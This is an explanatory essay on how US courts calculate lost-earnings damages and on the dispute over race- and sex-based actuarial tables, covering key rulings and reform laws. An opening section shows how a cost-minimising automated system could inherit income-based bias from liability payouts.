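# Earnings-based damages as a hidden source of discrimination in AI decisions that minimise cost

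## How courts price lost earnings and how machines weigh harms

When a court makes a careless driver pay for an injury, part of the payment covers wages the victim will no longer earn. If the driver leaves a surgeon and a kitchen porter with the same disabling injury, the surgeon's claim will usually cost more. If a machine chose its actions to minimise expected compensation, that objective would favour taking more care around the surgeon, even without an instruction to do so or a record of what either person earns.

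The legal half of that argument is ordinary accounting, which courts have done in much the same way for decades, while the other half depends on what engineers program the machine to minimise.

### What a damages award is for

A tort is a civil wrong, such as a negligent injury, for which the wrongdoer must pay the victim. The payment is mainly compensatory damages, which are meant to put the victim where they would have been without the injury. Lawyers call this making the victim whole. Economic damages cover financial loss, mainly medical costs and lost earnings. Noneconomic damages cover pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment or companionship. They follow looser rules and can be the larger part of an award.

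In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described a lost-earnings award as a rough attempt to put the worker "in the position he would have been in had he not been injured". Pfeifer, who loaded coal barges, slipped on snow and ice that his employer had negligently left on a barge, and could never again do more than light work. He earned $26,025 a year and had 12½ years to go until he was 65. The trial judge multiplied the two to get $325,312.50, then subtracted $66,352 that Pfeifer could still earn at the minimum wage and $33,079.14 that he had already received under a statutory scheme. Adding $50,000 for pain and suffering brought the award to $275,881.36. A colleague who earned twice as much would have received about $601,000 for the same injury, with the same deductions.

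*Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a reference manual on scientific evidence, expresses the same aim as a subtraction. Economic damages are the position the plaintiff (the person suing) would have been in without the harmful act, minus the plaintiff's actual position. This doesn't measure how badly the person is hurt. Someone who loses a hand, retrains and ends up in a better-paid job may have no lost earnings.

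### From a wage to a lump sum

The judge in Pfeifer's case did not adjust the award for the interest it could earn. The victim gets one payment now for wages that would have arrived over many years, and can invest it in the meantime. The court therefore has to reduce each future wage to its present value, which is the sum that would grow into that wage if safely invested today. The interest rate in this calculation is the discount rate. The judge had treated a Pennsylvania rule as binding, and that rule assumes that future inflation and interest cancel out. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back so that the judge could choose a rate deliberately.

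Lost earning capacity is the present value of what the victim could have earned but for the injury. With all the steps in place, the formula is:

lost earning capacity = the sum, over every future year t, of (chance of being alive) × (chance of working) × (expected wage) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. *Torts and Discrimination* (Avraham, 2015) describes three kinds of statistical table that can supply the other terms. A life table, or mortality table, gives the chance of surviving to each age, and courts also use it to decide how many years of medical care and pain the damages should cover. A worklife table gives the number of years that a person of a given age will probably spend in the labour force. American courts rely on it because the country has no general mandatory retirement age to use as a cut-off. A wage table gives average earnings,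 and courts use it mainly when the victim has no earnings record. Each kind exists as a demographic table, split by sex or sometimes race, and can also be a blended table for the whole population. Which version courts should use is disputed.

In 1983, Brookshire and Cobb introduced a method that estimates the chance of a person working by multiplying three probabilities: that the person would be alive, that they would be in the labour force, and that a person in the labour force would have a job. According to *The Importance of Statistically Measured Worklife Expectancy*, the first comes from the US Life Tables and the other two from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

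Courts disagree about which years to count as a victim's working life. Smith (1983) described three practices in *Using the appropriate worklife estimate in court proceedings*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics reply to comments from expert witnesses. Some courts deduct for possible early death and for time out of the labour force. Others assume that the victim would have lived a normal lifespan. A third group awards damages for every year up to final retirement, whether or not the victim would have worked, reasoning that the injury took away the option to work.

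The choice can make a large difference to the award. Boudreaux, one of the people Smith was replying to, calculated the loss of a $25,000 income from the age of 30. Paying for every year up to retirement gave about $342,000 for a man and $341,000 for a woman. Deducting the average time out of the labour force, spread evenly over the years, gave $317,000 for the man and $217,000 for the woman. Their wage and age are the same, so the $100,000 gap comes entirely from how the calculation treats time out of work. Gilbert (2018), in *Worklife Expectancy and Earning Capacity in Personal Injury Cases*, points out that ordinary worklife tables subtract time that people choose to spend out of work, whereas the law aims to compensate for earning capacity, which is what a person could have earned.

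Courts estimate an employed adult's expected wage by starting from actual pay. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed trial courts to raise it for promotions and productivity growth supported by evidence. Ideally, the figure also includes fringe benefits and excludes tax. Wage growth raises the award and discounting lowers it, so *For What It's Worth* (Goodman 2017) combines them into a single rate, interest minus growth. Courts can include inflation in both the growth rate and the discount rate, or in neither. The Supreme Court said that in cases like Pfeifer's it would accept any discount rate between 1 and 3 per cent from courts that leave inflation out, provided the trial court explained its choice.

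The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) is a federal programme, not a court, but it publishes its whole method. VCF's *Section 2* (2026) uses a general-population table to estimate working lives. It cuts projected earnings by 6 per cent for the risk of unemployment, because worklife tables count people looking for work as well as people in it. It assumes that a 25-year-old's pay grows by about 8 per cent a year, slowing to 3 per cent from the age of 52, while its after-tax discount rates range from 2.2 to 2.7 per cent. Growth outpaces discounting at every age, so, up to an annual cap, each year of a career adds more to the award than the year before. The VCF describes its assumptions as more generous to victims than the usual ones in litigation, which seems plausible for its growth and discount rates.

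When a victim dies, the standard calculation subtracts what he or she would have consumed personally, because the family has lost only the part of the earnings that would have reached it. In VCF's *Economic Loss Illustrations* (2011), the economic loss for a 30-year-old earning $50,000 was $2,049,868 for total disability. For death, it was $1,797,098 if the person was married with two children and $745,037 if single and childless. The deduction also widens the gap between high and low earners, because people on low incomes spend a larger share of their money on themselves. The VCF figures for 30-year-olds earning $70,000 and $10,000 differ by a factor of 4.4 for disability and 7.6 for the death of a single person without children.

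An adult with payslips has personal evidence of what they would have earned. A child has almost none, and an adult who is just starting out or has spent years away from paid work has little. In such cases, as Betsey (2020) explains in *Compensating vs. Making One Whole*, the economist has to use averages to estimate the person's lifespan, schooling, working years, wage and wage growth. One accepted method predicts a child's schooling largely from the parents' education and social background, then bases the wage on that schooling. Goodman reports that other experts offer several totals, one for each level of education the child might have reached. In *Childs v. United States* (1996), which Goodman cites and in which the victims were a six-year-old and an unborn child, a federal court called the mathematical precision of such valuations "illusory". Tables of averages still supply nearly all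 of the award in a case like that, so any bias in them carries over into the total.

### One award worked through

Suppose an accident leaves a hypothetical ten-year-old permanently unable to work. A blended table supplies the averages, rounded here. The child could have worked for 45 years, from age 20 through 64. In an average year of that period, the chance of being alive is 95 per cent, the chance of working if alive is 80 per cent, and the wage is $50,000 at today's prices. Real tables give a different chance for each age, but a single average keeps the calculation short. The discount rate, net of inflation and wage growth, is 2 per cent.

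Expected earnings in each working year are 0.95 × 0.80 × $50,000, or $38,000. The first working year is ten years away, so its earnings have a present value of $38,000 ÷ 1.02^10, or about $31,200. The last is 54 years away, and its earnings have a present value of about $13,000. The present values for all 45 years add up to an award of about $938,000. Without discounting, the award would be $1.71 million.

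The table below changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented, except for the discount rates, which are the two ends of the U.S. Supreme Court's range.

| Input | Lower-award value | Higher-award value | Resulting awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $40,000 | $80,000 | $750,000 to $1,500,000 |
| Discount rate | 3% | 1% | $714,000 to $1,254,000 |
| Chance of working | 60% | 90% | $703,000 to $1,055,000 |
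| Chance of being alive | 90% | 100% | $888,000 to $987,000 |

The wage affects the total most, although the discount rate would have mattered more if the range of wages had been narrower. Wages and chances of working differ from child to child, so they affect who gets more, whereas a court that applies one discount rate to every ten-year-old changes all their awards by the same proportion. If an expert expects one child to take a degree and earn $80,000 and another to leave school at 18 and earn $40,000, the first claim is worth twice the second at any discount rate.

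### Expected cost, and what "magnitude" means

Machines that choose between actions often rank them with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number. The system tries to choose the action with the lowest number. For a vehicle, delay, fuel use and risk of collision might all add to the number. Because a collision is uncertain, its risk usually enters as an expected cost, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude.

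Suppose the surgeon and the porter are standing on opposite sides of a narrow street and an automated van has to pass between them. If the van passes closer to the surgeon, it has a 2 in 100,000 chance of injuring her. If it passes closer to the porter, who is nearer the kerb, it has a 3 in 100,000 chance of injuring him. The injury would be the same for either of them. If it counts as 100 units of physical harm, the expected harm is 0.002 units on the surgeon's side and 0.003 on the porter's, so the van passes closer to the surgeon, which is also the path less likely to hurt anyone.

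The magnitude of a harm can mean the physical harm itself, its cost to society or its cost to the operator. The cost to society includes everyone's losses, such as the victim's lost output, medical care, pain and the family's loss, no matter who bears them. The cost to the operator includes only what the operator expects to pay. For injuries, this is mainly expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay for a harm multiplied by the likely payment.

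Suppose every injury leads to a successful claim, which costs the operator $3 million in damages if the surgeon is injured and $1 million if the porter is. Suppose also that each injury causes a further $5 million of loss that nobody compensates.

| Meaning of magnitude | Pass closer to the surgeon | Pass closer to the porter | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.002 units | 0.003 units | Closer to the surgeon |
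| Cost to society | $160 | $180 | Closer to the surgeon |
| Cost to the operator | $60 | $30 | Closer to the porter |

When the van minimises only the operator's cost, it takes the path that is 50% more likely to injure someone. That path is also worse for society in this example, but this result depends on the size of the uncompensated loss. Lost output is a real loss to society too, so if the uncompensated loss had been below $3 million instead of $5 million, passing closer to the porter would also have cost society less. Much of the disagreement among economists of law is about whether lowering the operator's cost also lowers society's. Avraham reports the conventional view in the field, that steering risk towards people whose injuries cost less lowers the cost of accidents to society. He disagrees, arguing that the practice lowers only the wrongdoer's liability and moves the cost on to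 people who are already worse off.

The outcome that does more physical harm can have the smaller payout. On the VCF's 2011 figures, the single 30-year-old's death costs less than half as much as the same person's total disability, even when the death figure includes the fund's standard $250,000 for noneconomic loss and the disability figure includes nothing for pain. An operator that measured harm by its payouts would therefore rate killing that person as the less serious accident.

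An engineer might well end up with such a scale without meaning to. Designers can't measure the harm in an accident directly, so they use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another. A settlement is a convenient proxy for the severity of an injury because it is a single number the operator already has on file, and worse injuries do tend to cost more. But the settlement also depends on the victim's wage, so a system that treats settlements as severity will score the surgeon's injury as worse than the porter's identical one. Income can have proxies too. If past settlements were higher on a street of consulting rooms than on a street of restaurant kitchens, location alone is enough to make a collision on the first street look more expensive.

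## Race- and sex-based tables in American courts

When a victim has no earnings record, the damages estimate depends heavily on whether the expert uses a blended table or one split by race or sex. American courts have mostly accepted whichever table the expert chose.

### What a split table changes

The choice of table also affects adults whose salaries are known. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance news site, compared two hypothetical fast-food managers, each 30 years old and earning $60,000 a year when killed by a drunk driver. The estimate of lost earnings was $2,069,865 for a white man and $1,666,297 for a Black man. Because their salaries are the same, the gap of about $404,000 comes from the tables for life expectancy and years of work.

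For someone without a pay record, the assumed wage can also differ by race and sex. In *United States v. Bedonie* (2004), a criminal case in Utah, the judge had to set restitution for Brian Johnson, a Native American man who had recently finished high school when a drunk driver killed him. *Valuing the Lives of Plaintiffs of Color in Tort Law* (Ayotitla and Pesek, 2023) recounts that the court's expert first estimated the lost income at $433,562. He assumed that Johnson would have worked for about 37 years at 58 per cent of the average high-school graduate's pay. The judge asked for an estimate that ignored race and sex, and the expert gave $744,442 for the same schooling. The first estimate is 58 per cent of the second, so the wage adjustment explains almost all of the difference.

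Tables split by race or sex don't always lower awards for the group that earns less. The directions of the effects below come from Betsey, except for the effect of race on working years, which comes from Ayotitla and Pesek.

| Input | Who does better under a split table |
|---|---|
| Length of life | Women over men; Hispanic people over white people, and white people over Black people |
| Working years | Men over women; white people over racial minorities |
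| Schooling | Women over men; white people over Black and Hispanic people |
| Average wage | Men over women; white people over Black and Hispanic people |
| Personal spending, which courts often subtract when the victim dies | Men over women, because men spend slightly less on themselves |

The first row matters most when the victim needs care for life. Betsey gives life expectancy at birth as 81.3 years for white women and 76.6 for white men. Suppose a white girl injured at birth needs care costing $200,000 a year. Using the women's figure instead of the midpoint between the sexes adds about 2.4 years of care, or $470,000. But that money would be spent about 80 years from now, so at a discount rate of 2 per cent it is worth less than $100,000 today. Discounting reduces the benefit much less for a woman injured at 60. Whether women's tables help or hurt a plaintiff overall depends on how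 large her care costs are relative to her lost wages.

### The ferry and the lead paint

The best-known ruling against race-based tables concerned life expectancy, not wages. In 2003 a Staten Island ferry crashed because of New York City's negligence, leaving James McMillan quadriplegic. He sued for pain, suffering and the cost of his medical care, so his award depended on how long he would live. The City offered figures showing that Black quadriplegics die sooner than white ones, which would have reduced the years of care it had to pay for.

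In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), the federal trial judge Jack Weinstein rejected those figures as unreliable, partly because life tables still relied on four racial categories that the government had set in 1977 and took little account of mixed ancestry. He also thought that much of the apparent effect of race came from wealth and where people lived. One study he cited found that Black residents of the better-off parts of New York City fared as well as white people nationwide. McMillan's damages were also meant to buy him better care than the average American quadriplegic receives, so other patients' survival was a doubtful guide to his. Weinstein also held that using race to lower the estimate of McMillan's life expectancy would violate the Constitution's guarantees of equal protection and due process.

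Weinstein relied on figures for men of all races, especially men with quadriplegia, so his estimate still came from data split by sex. The City had a chance to file a brief defending the racial figures but did not, so he decided the point without hearing much opposing argument.

Seven years later the same judge applied the rule to earnings. A Brooklyn boy, not yet four at the time of the trial, had absorbed lead dust from the paint in his family's rented flat, and a jury found the landlord liable for the damage to the boy's nervous system. His mother had a master's degree and his father a bachelor's. Kenneth Reagles, the family's vocational expert, reported that all 14 relatives whose schooling he traced had finished high school and 60 per cent had a bachelor's degree. He thought the boy could have earned a master's. On cross-examination, the landlord's lawyer pointed out that only about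 7 per cent of Hispanic men earned one.

In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), Judge Weinstein stopped the questioning on his own initiative. He told the court, "We have professors as well as gardeners who are Hispanics," and instructed the experts to base their estimates on the child and his family. Neither side objected. In his written opinion, he called it unconstitutional to use race or ethnicity to predict a lower level of schooling and so reduce damages.

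PropertyCasualty360 reported that the landlord's economist, Bernard Lentz, took the child's ethnicity into account in an estimate of $1.5 million to $2.5 million. According to the trial record, Lentz's written report used Hispanic averages, but the judge excluded them before Lentz gave the jury his totals of $2,509,542 if the boy would have earned a bachelor's degree and $1,384,776 if he would have stopped at high school. Lentz's report said that 13.1 per cent of Hispanic men held at least a bachelor's degree. Weighting his two totals by that excluded rate gives about $1.53 million, compared with about $2.06 million using the relatives' rate of 60 per cent. The jury awarded a total of $2,005,000.

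### How far the rulings reach

A federal trial judge's decision binds only the parties to the case, and other judges, including those in the same courthouse, may follow it or ignore it. Sebok (2008), in *Judge Jack Weinstein's Ruling Barring the Use of Race*, observed within days of the *McMillan* decision that it affected only one man unless other judges agreed with its logic. *Kimpson* is also narrow. It forbids using race and ethnicity to reduce damages but leaves sex undecided, because the mother had claimed no physical injury or lost earnings of her own.

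Appeal courts have approved neutral figures without requiring them. In *United States v. Serawop* (2007), on appeal from the *Bedonie* decision, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Utah upheld the judge's use of statistics that ignored race and sex. The judge had treated the choice as discretionary and avoided the constitutional question. In 1988 another appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to reduce the estimate of a female victim's working life by 40 per cent. Other courts have used figures based on race and sex. Goodman cites a federal court in Connecticut that in 1996 calculated damages from the working life of an average white woman.

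In *Use of Damages Tables that Discriminate Against Women and People of Color*, a 2019 letter to the National Association of Forensic Economics, 16 advocacy groups wrote that every court to consider the issue in the previous two decades had denounced the practice. But very few courts had considered it. In *Making Black Lives Matter* (2019), White counted three that had struck down race-based tables, in *Bedonie*, *McMillan* and *Kimpson*. Ayotitla and Pesek still relied on the same three cases in 2023, and they described race-based data as standard practice. Some state legislatures have gone further than the courts. Published opinions are a poor guide to actual practice because most injury claims settle without a judge having to write about the tables.

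### The case for accuracy

Defenders of the tables argue that damages are meant to restore what the individual plaintiff lost. Goodman puts the point from the defendant's side, saying that defendants should pay for the harm they caused. On this view, if employers would have underpaid the victim anyway, the careless driver who injured the victim did not cause that shortfall and should not have to pay for a wrong done by others.

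One objection to race- and sex-based tables is that the law compensates earning capacity, which a discriminatory wage understates. In *Wheeler Tarpeh-Doe v. United States* (1991), the government proposed using Black men's wages for a plaintiff with a Black father and a white mother. The court refused to build existing discrimination into the award and used the average earnings of all persons. White objects more broadly that somebody has to choose the position to which damages restore the victim, and that this choice involves a value judgement. She thinks this matters most when the defendant is the government, whose past dealings with a citizen may have helped create the disadvantage. Her example is Jordan Edwards, a Black 15-year-old whom a Texas police officer shot dead in 2017. She puts his lost earnings at about $2.1 million, against just under $3 million for a white boy. Her calculation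 includes wages for every remaining year of life, even in old age, so the ratio of about 70 per cent is more informative than either total.

The next premise is that group averages improve the forecast. Stan Smith, a forensic economist in Chicago, told PropertyCasualty360 that economists like figures "as specific to the person as are available". This is statistically sound if two groups differ and nothing else is known about a person, because guessing the group's own average will usually miss by less than guessing the overall average. But courts often know more. When Weinstein asked Reagles how his opinion would change without the Hispanic averages, Reagles said that it would not change materially. His answer is weak evidence because he was the family's witness, but it is unsurprising from an expert who had the schooling of 14 relatives.

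Everyone also belongs to many groups, and the expert has to decide which of them count. Martha Chamallas, a law professor at Ohio State, argues that this choice is a judgement. She says that Baptists earn less on average than Catholics, but that nobody uses religion to predict a person's earnings. The Spizman-Kane model, which economists widely use to predict how much schooling a child would have had, does include the religion in which the child grew up, but it still supports her larger point. Some people would find the use of religion as objectionable as the use of race.

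The first two premises imply that a blended table gives the wrong damages for most claims. If the group averages are right, people in groups below the overall average receive too much and people in groups above it receive too little. Betsey notes the argument that a blended life table overcompensates men, while a male table undercompensates women.

Cahill, Spizman and Carson (2021), in *A Closer Look at Race, Ethnicity, and Gender Neutral Models*, tested who would lose from neutral figures. They took about 3,000 combinations of family characteristics, such as parents' schooling, family income and number of siblings, for girls and as many for boys. For each one they predicted the child's schooling and lifetime earnings, with and without race, ethnicity and sex. The neutral version lowered the estimate for some members of the groups that reformers want to protect, mostly girls. The study counts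 every combination once, however rare it is in the population, so it shows that some people would lose but not how many. The economists also had no figures for working years by race, which they acknowledge could affect their conclusions.

A one-way rule like the one in *Kimpson* avoids most of these losses because it forbids only reductions. A plaintiff could then use a women's table for care costs and a blended table for wages. Jimmy Chong, an injury lawyer in Delaware, told PropertyCasualty360 that he would prefer to keep race and sex out of the calculation but would use them whenever they helped a client. A one-way rule is a defensible way to protect victims, but it can no longer be justified as the better forecast, and defendants can fairly complain that the choice of table always goes against them.

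### Yesterday's wages in tomorrow's awards

Critics mainly object that the tables carry past discrimination into the future. Cahill and colleagues accept that earnings data almost certainly contain the effects of discrimination, but reply that economists typically use current rather than historical data for a child.

Current earnings data can still reflect the labour market of decades ago. In *Kimpson*, Weinstein reproduced Census Bureau estimates of earnings over a 40-year career of full-time work. A white man with a bachelor's degree was estimated to earn $2.85 million, compared with $2.03 million for a white woman with the same degree and $2.79 million for a Hispanic man with a master's. The Bureau calculated each figure from a single survey period by adding up the median pay of eight age groups, from 25–29 to 60–64. The estimate for the last five years of a toddler's projected career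 was therefore based on the pay of people born in the 1940s, who had entered a labour market with far fewer openings for women and minorities. An expert who applies these gaps to the toddler assumes that they will last into the 2070s.

It's harder to say how much of the gap between men and women is due to discrimination. Cahill and colleagues cite Even and Macpherson (2020), who found that observable factors explain most of the gap among recent cohorts. They also cite Cortés and Pan (2020), who found that having a first child can cut women's earnings relative to men's by up to 40 per cent five to ten years later. Neither finding settles whether a court should predict that a particular girl will have children and earn less as a result. Observable factors can also reflect unequal treatment, for instance in who is expected to stay at home.

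Critics, including Weinstein in both cases, also say that race is too crude a predictor for a child. White wants the tables abolished but thinks this argument is weak, because it applies equally to any table of averages. A blended table is even cruder. The better reply is that an expert can use evidence about the family instead of race, but this helps some children much more than others. It helped the boy in *Kimpson* because his parents were graduates. Lead poisoning mostly affects poor children, many of them Black or Latino, and evidence about their families would often predict little schooling and low wages. Yuracko and Avraham (2018), in *Valuing black lives*, accept that abolishing race-based tables would not make awards race-neutral, which they argue would require much more radical changes to tort law.

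### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In 1994, Chamallas published the first argument that the tables breach this guarantee, and she and Jennifer Wriggins returned to the subject in their book *The Measure of Injury* (2010). On Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, Wriggins called Yuracko and Avraham's article the most detailed explanation yet of why race-based tables are unconstitutional.

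The equal protection guarantee restrains governments, but the person who picks the table is usually a private expert working for a private party. Ayotitla and Pesek set out two replies to this difficulty from Chamallas. The first is that a court that admits the figures uses them to define what the law of damages requires, and the second is that the court's own procedures turn an economist's opinion into expert evidence. Yuracko and Avraham add that a judge who admits the figures gives official effect to the private and public bias behind them. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete Co.* (1991), which Weinstein cited, when it treated a private litigant's race-based exclusion of jurors as state action.

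These replies are persuasive when a judge overrules an objection and lets the jury hear the race-based figures, but weaker when nobody objects. White reports that plaintiffs' lawyers routinely agree to the tables. A settlement may involve no ruling to challenge, although a firm rule for trials would change what each side expected from a trial and therefore what it offered to settle. The difficulty mostly disappears when the government is the defendant, as it was in *McMillan*.

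Defenders also deny that the tables are racial classifications in the constitutional sense, comparing them to a description of a suspect in which race is only a physical detail. The comparison is weak because a description helps the police find one person, while a table predicts how long someone will work, and for what pay, from the work and earnings of other members of the group.

If a table is a racial classification by the state, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The most obvious interest is the accuracy of awards. Even if a court accepted that as compelling, a racial average would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored in a case like *Kimpson*, where the parents' schooling was better evidence. The defendant has a somewhat better argument when the court knows almost nothing about the child, though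 the court could still use a blended table.

Classifications by sex face a less demanding test than classifications by race. Wriggins suggests this may be why Yuracko and Avraham leave sex-based tables out of their article. Courts could therefore reject race-based tables and keep sex-based ones, which economists use more.

### What the experts say they do

The evidence on economists' habits is old. In 2006 and 2009 the National Association of Forensic Economics asked its members about a two-year-old African American boy who would never be able to work and whose parents were high-school graduates. The question was which data they would use to estimate his loss. Betsey gives the answers:

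| Data the economist would use | 2006 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Split by sex only | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| Split by race only | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Split by both | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Neither | 12.2% | 7.7% |

About 44 per cent of the economists surveyed in 2009 would have used race-based data, and 92 per cent would have used sex-based data. Cahill and colleagues object that the 92 per cent figure appears nowhere in the survey, but it is the sum of two of the answers. They are right to be wary of how people quote it, since the economists were answering one hypothetical question, not reporting what they had done in real cases. Some respondents had misgivings about such data, while others thought that leaving it out would be politically correct but unsound.

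The association dropped the question from its 2015 survey and, according to Betsey, had not asked it again as of 2020. In their 2019 letter, the advocacy groups asked the association to condemn tables that lower awards for women and people of colour, and to add equality to its ethical principles. They addressed the letter to Kevin Cahill, then the association's president, who later co-wrote the study of neutral models.

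Lawyers seem to give the matter less thought than economists do. The expert in *Bedonie*, who had done thousands of lost-income analyses, testified that nobody had ever asked him for neutral figures in a wrongful death case. Chamallas found that injury lawyers she spoke to didn't know their own experts' reports might take race and sex into account. White describes a lawsuit over prison conditions in which the plaintiff's side challenged the use of the victim's social and economic status to estimate his earnings, but its own expert used a race-based table that lowered the claim.

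Vocational experts estimate which jobs a person could have done, and tend to start from the individual. Reagles told the *Kimpson* jury that for a child he looks at the education and work of the parents and other relatives, whether both parents live at home, and the family's income. He also listed ethnicity. The 2023 ethics code of the Commission on Rehabilitation Counselor Certification, which covers many of these experts, directs them to reduce bias and minimise discrimination.

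### The NFL's test scores are a separate matter

The race-adjusted test scores in the National Football League's concussion settlement helped to decide whether a retired player had dementia, and so whether he qualified for a payment at all. People often confuse these scores with earnings tables, and even *Flag on the Play*, a paper on the settlement, treats them as a way of estimating lost earning capacity.

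Doctors compared each player's cognitive test results with the average for people like him, and they used a lower average for Black players. Suppose the expected score is 50 for a white player and 45 for a Black player, and a diagnosis requires a result at least 10 points below expectation. If both players score 38, they are 12 and 7 points below, so only the white player qualifies. Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, two Black former players whose claims had failed, sued over the practice in August 2020. A federal judge dismissed their suit in March 2021 and sent the dispute to mediation. Later that year the league and the players' lawyers agreed to remove race from the scoring. The agreement changed who could claim from the settlement but does not affect how courts calculate lost earnings.

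## Laws and rulings that replace the tables

Judge Weinstein's rulings bound only the parties in front of him, so wider changes had to come from legislatures, higher courts abroad and compensation funds. Removing a demographic table means replacing it with another figure, such as a blended average, the other sex's average, a national wage or a fixed sum. Most reforms remove race, and often sex, from the forecast of what someone would have earned. Few change the use of the person's actual earnings, so nearly everywhere they apply, injuring a surgeon still costs more than injuring a porter.

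### Laws that forbid reductions

*Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) added Section 3361 to the California Civil Code, effective January 1, 2020. Under the section, estimates, measures, and calculations of past, present, or future damages for lost earnings or impaired earning capacity in personal injury and wrongful death cases "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". The section's wording was the same in 2026.

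Engstrom and Rabin (2019), in *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*, report that the state assembly passed the bill 78 to 0. To illustrate the stakes, they cite a 2016 *Washington Post* calculation in which tables split by race and gender would give a 20-year-old Black woman $1.24 million in lost wages, and a white man of the same age with the same schooling and injury $2.28 million.

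An earlier draft of California's bill would have stopped any calculation of civil damages from "being based on, or considering" these traits. In May 2019 the legislature amended the bill to forbid only reductions in damages based on them. A plaintiff in California may therefore still use race or sex to raise an award, as under the one-way rule in *Kimpson*.

Civil Code section 3361 doesn't specify the figure below which an award must not fall. J.S. Held's *How Has Civil Code 3361 Impacted Economic Damages*, a paper from a consultancy that calculates lost earnings, describes interpretations that economists have discussed. One is to use men's earnings and working years for a woman. Another is to run the calculation on both men's and women's data and let the court choose. An economist could also use data for the whole population, but this would give a woman a smaller award than men's data would,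 because it includes women's lower pay.

The section would have almost no effect if courts accepted a defendant's argument that a women's table is only the starting point for the estimate and so reduces nothing. That argument also fits poorly with the findings, where the legislature cites the lower damages that result from women's lower average wages as an example of the problem.

J.S. Held's worked example shows how much a girl's damages depend on the reading of Section 3361. It compares a boy and a girl born on the same day in 2014, both of whom would have taken a bachelor's degree and started work at 22. Women's data give the girl four fewer working years and lower pay at most ages, so her total is more than 30 per cent below the boy's. If, in round numbers, men's data give $1 million, women's data $700,000 and whole-population data $850,000, the girl gets $1 million on the reading most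 generous to her and $850,000 on the neutral one. The boy's economist can use the men's table on either reading, because Section 3361 does not forbid it, so the neutral reading only halves the gap.

The California section does not cover medical costs or pain and suffering. James McMillan, the paralysed ferry passenger, was suing for those losses, so the section's operative sentence would not have helped him in a California court. He would have had to rely on the findings that precede it. Under one of those findings, it is against the state's public policy to use statistical tables alone to reduce a plaintiff's civil damages because of membership in a protected class.

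New Jersey and the District of Columbia have since adopted the same one-way rule with longer lists of traits. New Jersey's *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages*, approved in January 2022, adds gender identity or expression and sexual orientation. The D.C. Council's *Stormiyah Denson-Jackson Economic Damages Equity Act of 2022* also covers religion and national origin. According to the D.C. Code, it applies to every claim not resolved by February 23, 2023, including claims over earlier injuries.

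Under a second New Jersey rule, a court may not base damages on statistical tables alone unless all the parties agree. This pushes experts towards evidence about the individual, which is mostly pay records for an adult and often the parents' schooling and work for a child. A child from a poor family can therefore still get a low earnings forecast, even when the forecast does not use race.

None of these laws restricts the use of income. A California court should now refuse to lower the award for the Black fast-food manager in PropertyCasualty360's comparison, who earned the same salary as the white manager. But if one manager earned $60,000 and the other $30,000, the second claim for lost earnings would still be worth about half the first. Similarly, if an employer paid a woman less than a male colleague because of her sex, an economist could still base her award on her actual salary, since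 doing so doesn't itself reduce the award on the basis of sex.

### Laws that forbid any use of race or sex

Oregon banned racial data a year before California, although Engstrom and Rabin call California's law the first of its kind. The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4008* (2018), in force since January 1, 2019, makes a calculation of future earning potential inadmissible in any civil action if it takes the plaintiff's race or ethnicity into account. The judge must also tell the jury not to consider either one. The ban also prevents a plaintiff from a high-earning ethnic group from using that group's average to claim more.

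Oregon's law doesn't mention sex, so it doesn't restrict sex-based tables, which economists use more often than race-based ones. It may not have changed much about the use of race either. Channa Newell, a counsel at the legislature, wrote in a staff summary that racial calculations were not explicit in Oregon but might happen. In another summary, Newell noted that some states already barred such data through jury instructions.

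A bill in Congress would apply Oregon's approach to both race and sex. Senator Cory Booker introduced the *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025* in the Senate as S. 2190 on June 26, 2025, and Representative Sean Casten introduced its companion, H.R. 4161, in the House the same day. The bill would bar any "court of the United States" from awarding damages using a calculation of future earning potential that "takes into account" the plaintiff's actual or perceived race, ethnicity or sex. It defines sex to include gender identity and sexual orientation.

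Unlike California's rule, the federal bill would stop people from benefiting from the split tables. In the example above, the boy would lose the men's table and both children would get $850,000. The federal rule would close the gap completely, partly by lowering the boy's award, whereas California's rule can close it only if economists use men's figures for everyone. A defendant who objects to one-way rules would have less reason to object to the federal bill.

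The ban applies only in a "Court of the United States", which means a federal court, but state courts hear most injury claims. The bill provides only guidance for state courts. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Labor would have to produce guidance to help forensic economists develop earnings tables that don't rely on race, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. By the same deadline, the Secretary and the Attorney General would have to write guidance for the states on calculating future earnings without bias. The ban also covers only civil actions, so it would not have applied to the criminal restitution in *Bedonie*.

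The bill defines a future earnings table as one that takes account of median earnings in a geographic region. If the Labor Department followed that definition closely, the new tables could project lower earnings for a child in a poor region than for a child in a rich one. The tables would no longer use race or sex, but some of the racial gap would remain where people of different races live in different regions.

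The bill's most useful provision for researchers may be a study of personal-injury damages awarded under federal law, broken down by type of case and by protected class. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, would have a year to conduct the study and six more months to report to Congress. The study would leave out state-law claims, and a gap between groups would be hard to interpret without data on injuries, ages and incomes. A separate study would examine how to account for age and disability without violating equal protection.

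The U.S. Senate bill was still with the Judiciary Committee in July 2026, with no hearing or amendment on record. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Earlier versions from 2016, 2019 and 2023 did not become law.

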